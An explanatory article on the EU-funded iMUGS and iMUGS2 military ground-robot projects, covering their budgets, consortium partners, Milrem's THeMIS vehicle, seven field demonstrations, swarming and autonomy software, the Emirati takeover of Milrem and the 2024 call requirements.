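# iMUGS and iMUGS2: the European Union's uncrewed ground vehicle projects

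## What are iMUGS and iMUGS2, and who pays for and builds them?

iMUGS (integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System) was a European project to develop military ground robots. It ran from late 2020 to May 2023 on a budget of €32.6 million. Thirteen companies and institutes from seven EU countries designed a common architecture for such robots, meaning a plan of the parts and of how they connect, and tried it out on a small tracked vehicle from Estonia. Its successor, iMUGS2, runs from 2025 to 2028 with about €55 million, and its partners have promised systems that infantry could take into combat. The European Union pays more than nine tenths of both budgets. Milrem Robotics, the Estonian company that makes the tracked vehicle, leads both consortia.

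An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with nobody aboard, driven either by a remote operator or by its own software. Older documents say "unmanned", which is what the U in iMUGS stands for. The vehicle in iMUGS, Milrem's THeMIS, is essentially a flat deck between two tracks. It can carry ammunition and water, evacuate a wounded soldier on a stretcher, or serve as a lookout post when fitted with a camera on a mast. The ammunition rack, stretcher and mast are payloads, and a vehicle that accepts all of them without a rebuild is modular. Weapons are payloads too, and armed versions of THeMIS exist.

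An uncrewed ground system (UGS) consists of one or more vehicles and their payloads, radios, software and control stations. The THeMIS vehicle was already on the market when iMUGS began, so the project's task was to develop the system around it.

### Where the money comes from

The grant for iMUGS came from the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), an EU scheme for joint weapons development. In 2021 the EU replaced it with the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for iMUGS2. In both schemes, groups of companies and institutes compete by answering a Commission call for proposals, and the winners sign a grant agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) reports that 60 of the 295 proposals in the Fund's 2024 round won grants. iMUGS2 was among them, with a maximum grant of €49,999,962.95 towards estimated costs of €54,895,060.73,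 or 91 per cent. The consortium announced the start of work in November 2025, in a press release carried by ASDNews as *European Consortium Launches iMUGS2* (2025).

For the first project, the Commission's factsheet lists a total cost of €32,595,365, a maximum EU contribution of €30,600,000 (93.9 per cent) and a duration of 30 months. Seven governments covered the remaining €1,995,365. *Milrem Robotics Led Consortium to Start the Development of the European Standard*, published by ASDNews when the consortium signed its grant agreement in December 2020, put the joint contribution of Estonia, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Latvia and Spain at €2 million. These states had also set the requirements for the system. On these figures, the companies themselves had nothing to pay.

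Under a development grant, the Commission covers the costs of agreed work up to a ceiling and receives reports, prototypes and demonstrations in return. Unlike an arms purchase, the grant does not supply any army with a fleet. If any of the seven states later ordered vehicles, it would decide on and fund those orders separately.

The Netherlands, by contrast, is paying for finished vehicles. In October 2025 its defence minister attended a signing ceremony for the delivery of more than 150 THeMIS to Ukraine at Dutch expense, as ASDNews reported in *Milrem Robotics to Deliver over 150 THeMIS UGVs to Ukraine* (2025). Sprenger (2026), in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, described the assembly line that Milrem and the Dutch firm VDL Defentec opened for the order in the town of Born. Sprenger puts the Dutch pledge at "more than 100", possibly counting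 only the vehicles from Born.

Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework in which EU member states agree to run defence projects together. Estonia led one of these projects, the Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS, without the M). PESCO's official leaflet, *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)*, dates the project from November 2018 to 2024 and names ten states, with Greece, Italy, Sweden and Hungary in a separate group. The only deliverables it lists are three sets of iMUGS reports to the Commission (technical, performance and financial). So in practice, iMUGS was the paid work under the iUGS agreement between governments.

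### Milrem and THeMIS

Milrem is based in Estonia, and its parent company is the Emirati firm EDGE Group. THeMIS stands for Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System. EDGE Group's data sheet for the cargo and casualty version, *THeMIS CARGO CASEVAC*, lists it as about two and a half metres long, two metres wide and 1,650 kg in weight. Its rated load is 750 kg and its maximum load is 1,200 kg. It can reach 20 km/h, climb a 60 per cent slope and wade through 60 cm of water.

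According to its maker, the vehicle runs for up to 15 hours on its hybrid drive with a full tank, but for an hour and a half at most in silent mode with a full load. A platoon that wants to bring supplies forward quietly therefore has a much shorter reach than the 15-hour figure suggests.

Its first operational deployment was in Mali, with Estonian platoons in the French-led Operation Barkhane. Karotamm, an Estonian staff officer, writes in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles on Operation Barkhane in Mali* that it hauled supplies around a base near the city of Gao for some months, then joined foot patrols from September 2019. In July a suicide bomber's vehicle carrying nearly 200 kg of explosive blew up a couple of metres from the robot, damaging its body, but it still worked. Soldiers drove it by remote control or hitched it to an armoured carrier, so the deployment tested the vehicle and its usefulness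 on patrol, but not self-driving.

According to Milrem's own summary in Joint Forces News' *THeMIS UGV Completes First Mali Deployment* (2020), the vehicle covered 1,200 km in more than 330 hours of operation between April 2019 and April 2020. That averages roughly walking pace and less than an hour a day. The vehicle evidently coped with heat, dust and volcanic rock, but it ran for too few hours to show much about how it would hold up under daily use. Both accounts also come from parties with a stake in the result. Karotamm, for example, quotes a senior officer as saying that Milrem and the Estonian forces had together become "a world-renowned reference" in the field.

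Ukraine is the larger test of THeMIS. Stronell's *Ukraine conflict*, citing the company, reports that the first vehicle there went to a charity in 2022 for evacuating casualties. Shephard Media's *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector* put the number delivered at 70 and reported that Milrem expected to reach 150 by the end of 2026. About 90 per cent are the plain cargo and stretcher model, which Ukrainian units may modify. Shephard Media believed that two were out of service, one of them after a hit from a small piloted drone. Milrem describes the vehicles as reliable and effective in combat, but it has not published hours, distances or breakdowns for Ukraine as it did for Mali. THeMIS is also only a small part of the robot fleet there. Defense News, which published Sprenger's article, had reported in April 2026 that Ukraine planned to field 25,000 ground robots.

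THeMIS has also gained customers elsewhere. Valpolini's *The IMUGS I project*, written around the project's final demonstration, counted ten international customers that had acquired the vehicle "for operational or testing purposes". By October 2026 the usual figure was 20 countries. Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026) described these as nations where THeMIS is "in use or part of robotics programs", which includes trials as well as fleets. The article reported that Hanwha Defence Australia had bought a single THeMIS and signed a memorandum on selling and perhaps building it locally.

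### Seven sub-projects, thirteen partners

The consortium divided iMUGS into seven sub-projects, each with a lead organisation. The division below follows Valpolini's list.

| Sub-project | Lead | Other members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integration | Milrem Robotics (Estonia) | None listed | Making the parts work together on THeMIS |
| Autonomy | Safran (France) | Milrem; Nexter (France); Diehl Defence (Germany) | Driving and obstacle avoidance without a remote driver |
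| Cyber security | Talgen (Estonia) | None listed | Detecting attacks on the vehicle and its satellite navigation |
| Communications | Bittium (Finland) | Latvijas Mobilais Telefons (Latvia) | Military radio and mobile phone networks |
| Swarming | Royal Military Academy (Belgium) | dotOcean (Belgium); Insta (Finland) | Dividing one task among several vehicles |
| Command, control and interoperability | GMV (Spain) | sol.one (Belgium) | The commander's shared picture and the operator's control station |
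| Crewed-uncrewed teaming | Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (Germany) | Nexter; Milrem | Soldiers and crewed vehicles working with robots |

Every state that contributed money has at least one organisation on the list, and every one except Latvia has an organisation leading at least one of the seven groups. Milrem belongs to three groups. The firms came from quite different industries, including mobile phone services (Latvijas Mobilais Telefons) and armoured vehicle manufacturing (Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Nexter).

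The number of partners varies between documents. The Commission's factsheet and a June 2020 Army Technology report on the award both list 14, and the report's list includes the Estonian Military Academy. By the grant agreement that December, the Academy was no longer a partner and the number had dropped to 13, where it stayed. The announcement gave no reason for the change.

Some of the names also changed. The 2020 lists include GT Cyber Technologies, (Un)manned and Insta DefSec. In their place, the European Commission's *EDIDP* (2022), an article on the project's fifth demonstration, lists Talgen Cybersecurity, sol.one and Insta Advance. The first is certainly a change of name, since the company register entry in Regia's *Talgen Cybersecurity OÜ* gives GT Cyber Technologies and Guardtime Cyber as former names of the same legal entity.

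Strong circumstantial evidence suggests that either (Un)manned changed its name to sol.one or sol.one took over its work as a successor. At the start of the project dotOcean, another Belgian partner, described (Un)manned as the developer of a certifiable ground control station and quoted its chief executive on "our patented Sol-software". Sol.one, which also calls itself Sol1, later described a certified ground station as its own part in the project. Joint Forces News' *iMUGS Consortium Secures European Funding* (2025) lists neither name among the 29 partners of iMUGS2, although it says the new consortium includes all the original ones. It lists Nexter and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann as KNDS France and KNDS Germany.

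### The "European standard"

Milrem and its partners set out in 2020 to develop "the European standard unmanned ground system". A standard is a published set of rules that lets parts from different makers work together. For a ground robot, those rules would have to specify the bolts and power sockets on the deck, the format of camera images, and the commands a control station can send to any vehicle. A Finnish radio would then work on a German robot under a Spanish command system, and an army could replace one of them without replacing the rest. Some rules of this kind already exist. Valpolini notes that GMV's command software follows NATO standardisation agreements 4559 and 5527 so that it can exchange information with other countries' command systems.

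The 2020 announcement also used the word in another sense, to mean a preferred product rather than an open set of rules. It forecast that Europe would need thousands of ground robots over the next 10 to 15 years, a market worth billions of euros, and that the iMUGS system would become "the preferred European solution". That would mostly mean more orders for Milrem and its partners, whereas shared interfaces make it easier for an army to buy from Milrem's competitors. The consortium had reasons to want both, and it built its prototype on its leader Milrem's own vehicle.

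Official descriptions of the aim were more modest. PESCO would count the project a success if it produced an architecture that "can become a standard for the follow-on projects". When iMUGS ended, Unmanned Systems Technology's *European Consortium Delivers Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System Project* (2023) reported that the partners had created a "European-wide architecture". An architecture becomes a standard only when governments require it in their orders and other manufacturers build to it, which a consortium cannot bring about by finishing its own work. The successor project is still pursuing that goal, and Czech Technical University, one of its members, describes the work up to 2028 in *Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System 2 (iMUGS2)* as "contributing to the development" of an EU-wide defence standard for uncrewed systems.

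## How does the iMUGS system work, and what did its demonstrations show?

The iMUGS system divides control of a group of robots among a command post, swarming software that shares out the task, and a computer on each vehicle that does the driving. The consortium first combined all three on THeMIS vehicles on 15 December 2022 at Lehnin, a German army training area about 50 km southwest of Berlin. In the scenario, three THeMIS scouted ahead of soldiers who had to take a village from a mock enemy. *Unmanned ground ops; iMUGS I close to completion*, by Valpolini for EDR Magazine, which attended by invitation, describes the day in detail.

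### From the commander's screen to the vehicle

Normally a commander sends a short order to a lieutenant, who makes a plan and instructs each vehicle. At Lehnin, according to Valpolini, the commander sat in an armoured shelter and entered the order on a screen as data: the mission (reconnaissance), the area, the number and type of ground and air vehicles available, and the types of sensor. The order then went to a computer instead of a lieutenant.

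Given such an order, the swarming software assigns each vehicle a task and calculates a rough route for it as a series of waypoints, or points to pass through. The vehicle's own computer then works out how to drive from one waypoint to the next. This description comes from *Dual use security robotics* (2023), by De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, which led the swarming sub-project.

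By default, software in the command vehicle, which has most of the computing power, plans using data from the whole team. This requires a good radio link, so each robot also carries a second planner with less computing power. If the link weakens or fails, the second planner takes over until the link returns, using the robot's own sensors and whatever data nearby vehicles can send. Engineers call planning from the command vehicle "global" swarming and coordination among the vehicles "local" swarming.

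Several companies supplied the driving software. Safran's part detects people, vehicles and roads in camera images. Nexter's part, which the company originally developed for its own robot, avoids obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. As the vehicle moves, the software also maps the surroundings and works out the vehicle's position on the map, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It can compare this map with a stored one to keep track of the vehicle's position when satellite navigation fails.

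Safran told Valpolini that its software could move to any other UGV with minimal adaptation. That would be a real step towards the common standard the consortium had promised, but the Lehnin demonstration did not test this. According to Diehl Defence's *iMUGS demonstration in Lehnin*, the other ground robots there included four Mattro Ziesel, small vehicles for carrying soldiers' loads, which used a separate autonomy kit that Diehl had developed alone.

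Sensor data returns to the command post over Bittium's mesh network, whose radios connect directly to one another. An industry source quoted by Stronell (2022) said that vehicles and soldiers could join or leave the network freely because it had no predefined structure. Any unit on the network can also take control of the connected robots. This is useful if a command post is lost, but it makes keeping intruders out important. At the command post, GMV's software combines the sensor data into a map that all friendly units share.

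### Losses, takeovers and cyber attacks

Kuldar Väärsi, Milrem's chief executive, told Valpolini that when enemy fire or a breakdown takes a vehicle out of action, the software divides its work among the remaining vehicles. It does the same when a vehicle runs low on fuel or battery. The operator can take a vehicle that is having trouble out of the swarm, steer it from the console and put it back later. The operator can also mark the areas where vehicles may drive themselves and those where a person must control them directly.

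Talgen equipped each THeMIS with a Cyber Defence System meant to detect and respond to supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a part or program before it reaches the vehicle. It also added a separate algorithm that checks for attacks on satellite navigation. When the algorithm detects one, it raises an alert and triggers the Cyber Defence System to switch to another way of navigating.

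Analysts review the experience from the field and choose what goes into the software's next round of learning, so the software does not retrain itself on what happens in an exercise. Valpolini was told that training has constraints that could lead to "undesired results" if the software learned them. For example, if safety officers had closed a meadow for the day, software that learned directly from the exercise might then avoid meadows in a war.

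### Seven demonstrations

The first three events focused mainly on radio links and remote control. In Estonia, according to ASDNews' *iMUGS Consortium Demonstrated Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capabilities, Led by Milrem Robotics*, a Boxer armoured carrier towed a THeMIS into the area. Soldiers operated a THeMIS with a tethered drone from out of sight to find an enemy position and direct fire at it. They also used a THeMIS to retrieve a casualty from a crashed vehicle and then recover the vehicle.

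The mobile operator LMT ran the demonstration in Latvia. LMT (2021) reported that the troops and a robot switched from a military radio network to 4G and 5G. Defense Advancement's *5G Autonomous Military Solutions Showcased by iMUGS Consortium* (2021) describes two THeMIS vehicles. One carried surveillance equipment, a smoke launcher and a weapon station that was not part of the iMUGS project. The other carried the squad's equipment and a jammer to protect against improvised bombs.

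*iMUGS conducts Arctic demonstration, readies for swarming and autonomy trials* (Savage, 2022) reports a conference talk about the Finnish demonstration by Martin Jõesaar, the Estonian official who headed the participating states' project office. Jõesaar said the equipment had coped relatively well with the Arctic conditions, but snow had obstructed communications and the operator's live picture had lagged slightly. Delay and limited bandwidth were the biggest problem, and he questioned whether the picture was truly "live". LMT (2022) did not mention the lag in its own announcement.

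Savage gives no figure for the delay, but even a short one matters to an operator who steers by video. At its top speed of 20 km/h, a THeMIS travels more than five metres per second. Jõesaar hoped that 5G would help. Another remedy is onboard driving software, which does not have to wait for video to reach the operator.

| Place | Date | Lead | Task | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | June 2021 | Milrem Robotics | Finding a target; recovering a casualty and a vehicle | THeMIS working with drones and an armoured carrier |
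| Ādaži, Latvia | 23 September 2021 | LMT | Scouting and carrying equipment | Switching between military radio, 4G and 5G |
| Kajaani, Finland | March 2022 | Not named | Scouting, targeting, setting up an observation post | Operation in Arctic conditions |
| Marche-en-Famenne, Belgium | 2 June 2022 | Royal Military Academy | Mapping, scouting and resupply | Swarming, on small robots |
| Satory, near Versailles, France | October 2022 | Safran and Nexter | Scouting, resupply and casualty evacuation | THeMIS carrying out missions autonomously |
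| Lehnin, Germany | 15 December 2022 | Krauss-Maffei Wegmann | Scouting, then support for an assault | Swarming and autonomy together on THeMIS |
| San Juan del Viso, Madrid, Spain | 26 April 2023 | GMV | Surveillance and resupply | A swarm resuming an earlier surveillance mission |

Sources number these events differently. The Royal Military Academy called the Belgian event the fourth of six, and the European Commission called the French one the fifth, which makes Lehnin the sixth. GMV (2022) called Lehnin the "sixth and final" demonstration but also announced a further event in Madrid. Stronell, in *EU's iMUGS programme conducts final technology demonstration*, called Lehnin the fifth and final one. MilitaryLeak's *Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS) Consortium Demonstration 7 in Spain* (2023) counted the Madrid event as the seventh and dated it to May. The May date must be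 wrong, because GMV (2023) published its report of the event on 27 April.

### The Belgian resupply trial

In the conference paper *Human-Agent Teaming Between Soldiers and Unmanned Ground Systems in a Resupply Scenario*, Royal Military Academy researchers De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues (2023) describe the Belgian event, a mock battle for a village. A company of Belgian soldiers took part, with three THeMIS vehicles as scouts and a Boxer as the control vehicle. During the gunfight, five small Robotnik Summit robots collected ammunition from a set point and drove it to the soldiers. The system tracked the soldiers' positions automatically and used them to direct the robots.

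People could control the robots at three levels:

- A mission planner in the Boxer set the task on a screen, and the robots carried it out by themselves.
- A soldier on foot could have a robot follow at a safe distance, carrying supplies.
- For difficult manoeuvres, a soldier could take over the driving with a one-handed controller, which left the other hand free.

The researchers tried to keep the planner's screen simple, because a fleet of robots sends back more data than one person can follow.

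De Cubber and colleagues report that a "quantitative evaluation" showed the system had met all the technical requirements. However, their paper does not list the requirements or give any measurements, such as how long the deliveries took, how many failed, or how often a soldier had to take over. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since their institution led both the swarming work and the event, which about 200 guests from the defence world attended.

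The paper reports that the company of soldiers had to revise its procedures and tactics to work with the robots, which took "serious re-planning". An army that bought such a system would therefore have to pay for training as well as vehicles. The paper also acknowledges a large gap between what works in laboratories "or even during field trials" and what works in real operations, which must continue in all weather and on all terrain.

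### How mature was the swarming?

THeMIS gained swarming late in the project. In Belgium, the swarms consisted of the five Summits and five Kenny mapping robots from dotOcean, while the three THeMIS worked alongside them. Stronell (2022), in *EU consortium commences integration of swarming technology into THeMIS UGVs*, described the swarming vehicles as "makeshift", crude four-wheeled platforms with only GPS and a heading device. That description may fit the Kennys better than the Summits, but both were far simpler than a THeMIS.

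In France, three THeMIS vehicles carried out missions autonomously, but without swarming. The European Commission reports that dotOcean showed global swarming and Insta showed local swarming, both in simulator videos. On 27 October 2022, engineers began installing the swarming software on THeMIS at Nexter's site in Satory and expected to finish around 16 November. Chris Desomer, dotOcean's project manager, told Stronell that the team had already tested everything in simulation and just needed to check that its assumptions were correct.

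The Lehnin demonstration took place seven weeks after that work began. Jõesaar told Valpolini that the most important part was the first few minutes, when the three THeMIS scouted the area by themselves. The rest repeated scenarios and systems from earlier events. The vehicles then carried supplies and evacuated casualties while German soldiers captured the village and beat off a counterattack.

The move from simulation to three working vehicles took only seven weeks, which suggests that the preparation was sound. But the new part of the demonstration lasted only minutes. A demonstration in Madrid four months later added a little more evidence. GMV reports that two THeMIS vehicles working as a swarm carried out a surveillance mission, switched to a resupply mission and then resumed the surveillance.

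At Lehnin, Väärsi said that an operator previously had to give each vehicle its own task, but could now set one for the whole group, so a single person could deal with "10-20 systems at the same time or even more". The largest THeMIS swarm the project demonstrated had three vehicles. The demonstration in Belgium used ten small robots, split into two teams of five with different jobs. The control shelter at Lehnin had three workstations, and neither Valpolini nor Stronell says how many people supervised the three vehicles.

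The claim is plausible when no vehicle needs help, because entering an order for 20 vehicles takes little longer than entering one for three. But suppose each vehicle gets stuck once an hour and the operator needs three minutes to free it. That would take nine minutes of every hour with three vehicles and the whole hour with 20, leaving the operator no time to watch the map. The number of vehicles one operator can handle therefore depends mostly on how often they need help, which the consortium has not published. That rate would matter even more if the vehicles carried weapons.

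DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight* describes 2021 trials in which the US military research agency drew on a testbed of hundreds of small commercial drones and ground robots, including rovers the size of a backpack. Soldiers can pick up a stranded rover that small or leave it behind, but a stranded THeMIS weighs more than a tonne and a half, may be carrying a platoon's ammunition and could block a track. The trials make it more believable that software can divide work among many robots, but they provide little evidence about supervising 20 vehicles the size of a THeMIS.

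### Jamming, rough ground and enemy action

The demonstrations are good evidence that the parts work together, which is an achievement for a project whose main task was to connect equipment from different makers. At Lehnin, Spanish command software, Finnish radios, and French and German driving software all ran on or with an Estonian vehicle in front of military guests.

The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of reliability, because the organisers choose the route and the tasks and can rehearse. Before both the Belgian and the French events, the partners had weeks on site to connect and check their equipment. In a war, vehicles would often have to cross ground that nobody had prepared them for. De Cubber and colleagues write that current ground robots often rely on "unrealistic assumptions about the terrain knowledge". In a later project for the European Defence Agency, Combat Unmanned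 Ground Systems (CUGS), they aimed to have robots use their own sensors to judge whether ground is passable. This is harder than avoiding obstacles, because a lidar can detect a wall, but deep mud can have much the same shape as firm soil.

Jamming can affect both satellite navigation and the radio link. To deal with jammed navigation, the system has its mapping software and Talgen's attack detector. Krauss-Maffei Wegmann also reported in KNDS's *iMUGS demonstration in Lehnin* (2022) that Diehl's "follow me" mode worked there without GPS, using only cameras. That is encouraging, although following a person is easier than finding the way alone. One aim of the successor project is still to operate without satellite navigation, according to Baltic News' *Milrem receives 50 million euros and a leading role*.

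A jammed radio link would be a more serious problem, because the system plans from the command post by default. De Cubber and colleagues concede that central command "cannot always be ensured" in realistic operations, and that a force may want to keep radio silence. They describe iMUGS as focused more on global swarming, and CUGS as the project that would develop local swarming. Stronell, however, writes that the vehicles at Lehnin used local swarming. Väärsi's description of orders passing through a central layer fits global swarming better. Cutting the link mid-mission would have shown whether the vehicles could carry on alone, but neither Stronell nor Valpolini reports that anyone tried it.

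The mock enemy at Lehnin was meant to lose the village. Neither reporter mentions a vehicle dropping out under fire, so Väärsi's account of how the swarm makes up for a loss describes a software feature that neither reported seeing in use. A real enemy would also look for the robots. De Cubber and colleagues advise against lidar on military robots because enemy forces can easily spot it, but THeMIS depended on lidar to avoid obstacles. A vehicle scouting ahead of the infantry with its lidar on could reveal their approach.

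Measurements could settle some of these questions, for example measurements of how far the vehicles drove between interventions or how they performed with the radio link down. The consortium may have recorded such figures in the final reports it sent to the Commission in May 2023, but the PESCO leaflet gives no results. In their public closing statement, which appears in Defense Advancement's *European Defense Consortium Delivers Unmanned Ground System Project* (2023), the partners say they reached their "operative and technical objectives", but they also give no figures.

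## How did iMUGS2 come about, and what is it meant to deliver by 2028?

iMUGS ended in May 2023 and iMUGS2 began in November 2025, so the gap between the two projects was as long as the first project itself. While iMUGS was still running, the EU put the follow-on back by a year, and a state-owned company from the United Arab Emirates bought most of Milrem. By the end of 2028 the partners are due to show combat-ready ground robots working with soldiers in a three-day exercise in Norway. They want armies to be able to buy the results by 2030.

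### A year's delay

The original plan was for the European Defence Fund to request proposals in 2023 and for work to start in 2024. In 2022, Stronell reported in *SMi MRAS 2022* that EU officials were considering delaying this by a year or more to enlarge and speed up a project for a new main battle tank. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led several defence ministries to push for the tank.

Jõesaar, who ran the iMUGS project office for the participating states, later confirmed the delay to Stronell in *'iMUGS II' to be larger and better funded, but delay confirmed*. The call would come in 2024, and the winner would start work in 2025 and finish in 2028 or 2029. Jõesaar hoped to make it "the biggest EDF project to date". Its budget was 68 per cent larger than that of iMUGS, but well short of the biggest. In the same funding round, a helicopter project called ENGRT II won a grant of almost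 €100 million, twice as much as iMUGS2, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025).

### The Emirati takeover of Milrem

On 15 February 2023, three months before iMUGS ended, EDGE Group and Milrem announced that EDGE had acquired a majority stake in Milrem for an undisclosed price. Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, a German partner in iMUGS with a minority stake in Milrem, told Defense News only that it knew about the new shareholders.

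According to *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* (Sprenger, 2023), the Commission learned of the deal that same month, and the Estonian government heard of it only days before the announcement. Estonia's parliament had just passed a law on screening foreign investments, which would not take effect until September, so the defence ministry had no part in reviewing the sale.

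To keep jointly funded defence technology under European control, the EU regulation behind iMUGS barred companies "subject to control by a third country or a third-country entity", meaning a country outside the EU or an organisation based in one. It allowed an exception if the company's home government guaranteed that the foreign owner would not harm the EU's security interests and that project information would stay within the EU. The European Defence Fund has the same exception, so a foreign-owned company can take part if its government gives these guarantees and the Commission accepts them.

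The Commission began its review in March 2023. A spokesperson told Sprenger that any change of ownership at a company with an EU defence grant triggers such a review. But there seemed to be no precedent for a buyer from outside both the EU and NATO taking over the leader of a major project midway through. The Commission could withhold future funding or exclude the company if the guarantees were inadequate, but it was unclear how much further its powers went.

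In July an EU official told Defense News that iMUGS was still eligible and that "the guarantees presented by Estonia make Milrem compliant." The partners had finished their contracted work two months earlier, so the finding mattered mostly for Milrem's future bids.

The official did not say what the guarantees contain, so outsiders cannot judge how strong they are or whether they are enforced. Open questions include whether EDGE's managers can see technical files, who checks that they do not, and what Estonia could do about a breach. The public descriptions of the safeguards come from Milrem. Its spokesman cited "clear legal boundaries" on sharing sensitive EU and NATO information with EDGE, and its chief executive, Väärsi, said the Commission had now assessed the company's "very strict internal policies". The Commission's approval counts as evidence for the safeguards, since it could have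 ruled the other way.

The same issue arose with iMUGS2. The European Commission's *Call for EDF development actions implemented via actual cost grants* (2024) required every applicant under outside control to provide guarantees approved by the country where it was based. It also excluded projects whose results could be controlled or restricted by a country outside the scheme or a company from one. Because EDGE was its majority owner, Milrem needed approved guarantees for the new grant. The Commission must have been satisfied, because it selected the proposal under its eligibility rules and signed the grant agreement. But its award decision does not mention guarantees, so it is unclear whether Estonia reused the 2023 terms or gave new ones.

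### What the 2024 call required

The call for "multipurpose unmanned ground systems", listed as EDF-2024-DA-GROUND-UGS-STEP, opened on 20 June 2024 and closed on 5 November. The Commission wanted technology that European armed forces could start to use by 2030. A proposal could be out of scope if it ignored a "must" in the call text, and could score lower if it ignored a "should".

On mobility, the system must support infantry on foot, in trucks and in armoured vehicles, on every type of European terrain and in poor light and bad weather. It must also analyse the weather, the terrain and obstacles. This goes beyond the obstacle avoidance of iMUGS and would help it recognise ground that looks passable but is not. The call sets no minimum speed, slope or load.

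The European Commission asked for vehicles that can switch between remote control, partial autonomy and high autonomy. The software should call in a person if its confidence falls below a set level. The vehicles should also plan routes without satellite navigation, follow soldiers, and distinguish civilians and friendly units from possible threats.

Two of the requirements address weaknesses of the first project. Vehicles should be able to navigate mainly with passive sensors such as cameras, which, unlike the lidar on THeMIS, do not emit a signal. The link to the command post should also keep working under electronic attack.

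For interoperability, the call required a modular design with standard interfaces that could also work on other vehicles, including crewed ones that armies already own. At least two participating states also had to agree on common specifications and declare that they intended to buy the final product or use the technology together. This gives iMUGS2 some link to future customers, although the declaration does not commit a state to buying anything.

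For testing, the call required only a demonstration with a test scenario. It also suggested a practical exercise with infantry, lasting at least 48 hours, as a way to help armies accept the system. In *European High-Tech Consortium Submits Proposal for EDF Call* (2024), the winning iMUGS2 consortium promised a 72-hour operational trial.

A three-day trial could test things that the short iMUGS demonstrations could not, because crews have to refuel and repair vehicles, operators get tired, and the robots have to work at night. The trial will be useful to outsiders only if the partners publish how often vehicles broke down or needed help.

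### The larger vehicle

In 2022 the follow-on was expected to use a larger vehicle than THeMIS, with mobility comparable to a tank's and more autonomy. Stronell reported that Milrem's Type-X, a robotic combat vehicle that can carry a gun turret, was being promoted as the model. In March 2023, Defense News still said the next project would extend autonomy to larger vehicles.

The 2024 call asked for equipment and software that would fit most existing combat vehicles and let an army operate them without a crew. It dropped the idea of a single large robot, and it did not set a vehicle size or mention tank-like mobility. For vehicles that can run with or without a crew, the European Commission did not want an enemy to be able to tell from outside whether anyone was aboard.

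The winning proposal took the same approach. It covers "optionally manned" vehicles and the conversion of crewed ones, and Czech Technical University says the project will add autonomy and swarming to both new and older military vehicles. Larger vehicles are therefore still part of the plan, but their mobility will depend on which ones the partners choose. Public descriptions of the project do not name the vehicles.

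### The award and the three objectives

On 30 April 2025, the European Commission announced that it had picked 62 projects for a combined €910 million. Defense News (2025) listed iMUGS2 among the flagship projects. The formal award followed in September and showed that iMUGS2 had competed with COMBATS, a €63.9 million proposal led by the Spanish company Sener Aeroespacial. COMBATS also met the criteria, but the Commission placed it on a reserve list because there was not enough money for both.

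According to Shephard's *Next stage approved for major European robot programme*, the Commission and Milrem then signed the grant agreement, almost a year after the consortium submitted its plan. The grant leaves about €4.9 million of the costs uncovered. Under the call, the consortium had to show that states or companies would pay the rest, but the award decision does not name them.

The launch statement, in ASDNews' *European Consortium Launches iMUGS2 to Advance Interoperable Unmanned Ground Systems*, gives three objectives:

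- Develop and demonstrate combat-ready ground robots that support soldiers on foot.
- Work out how ground robots and drones can help an infantry battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, and how they can work with forces in other domains.
- Improve the open architecture, and the methods for maintaining and upgrading equipment over its lifetime, so that they work with both existing and future vehicles.

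The 2028 exercise is only meant to show that the system works. The iMUGS2 consortium says the system should be ready for national procurement by 2030, so "combat-ready" does not mean that armies will have it in service when the project ends.

### Who takes part

The consortium has 29 partners. Two of them, Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), are from Norway, which is not in the EU, although several sources, including the Royal Military Academy's *iMUGS2*, place the partners in 15 EU member states.

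Counted by home country, the iMUGS2 partners come from 14 EU states and Norway, which takes part in the Fund as an associated country. The consortium's own 2024 statement refers to "15 EU member states" in one place and 15 "member states and associated countries" in another; the second is correct. The award decision cannot confirm the count because it names only Milrem, the coordinator. All seven iMUGS countries are also in iMUGS2, and the new ones are Austria, Czechia, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Norway.

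| | iMUGS | iMUGS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €32.6 million | €54.9 million |
| EU grant | Up to €30.6 million | Up to €50.0 million |
| Partners | 13, from 7 EU states | 29, from 14 EU states and Norway |
| Vehicles | Mainly THeMIS, with small robots for early swarming tests | New and existing military vehicles, including converted crewed ones; models not named |
| Type of trial | Seven demonstrations in partner countries | Three major demonstrations, ending with a three-day exercise |
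| Promised result | A common architecture, shown on working vehicles | Combat-ready systems that armies could buy by 2030 |

### The schedule and a possible iMUGS3

In August 2026, Shephard's *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028* reported that the consortium planned three major demonstrations before the end of 2028. The last will be the three-day exercise in Norway, matching the 72 hours promised in the proposal. According to the launch statement, the partners would begin with operational concepts, the architecture and technical development. The public information for 2026 mostly covers these plans and includes no measured results from iMUGS2 trials.

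The partners are already considering an iMUGS3, as might be expected, since the 2024 call required a detailed plan for the phases after the project. But a third development project could give governments a reason to put off buying. If the exercise goes well, an order from the states that declared an intention to buy or use the technology would be a better sign of progress than another project.

### Buying quickly or waiting for common standards

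Ukraine is moving much faster than iMUGS2. Its reported plan for 25,000 ground robots shows how many an army at war thinks it needs. iMUGS2 took a year to get from the proposal to the start of work, and it will still be developing and testing its system in 2028.

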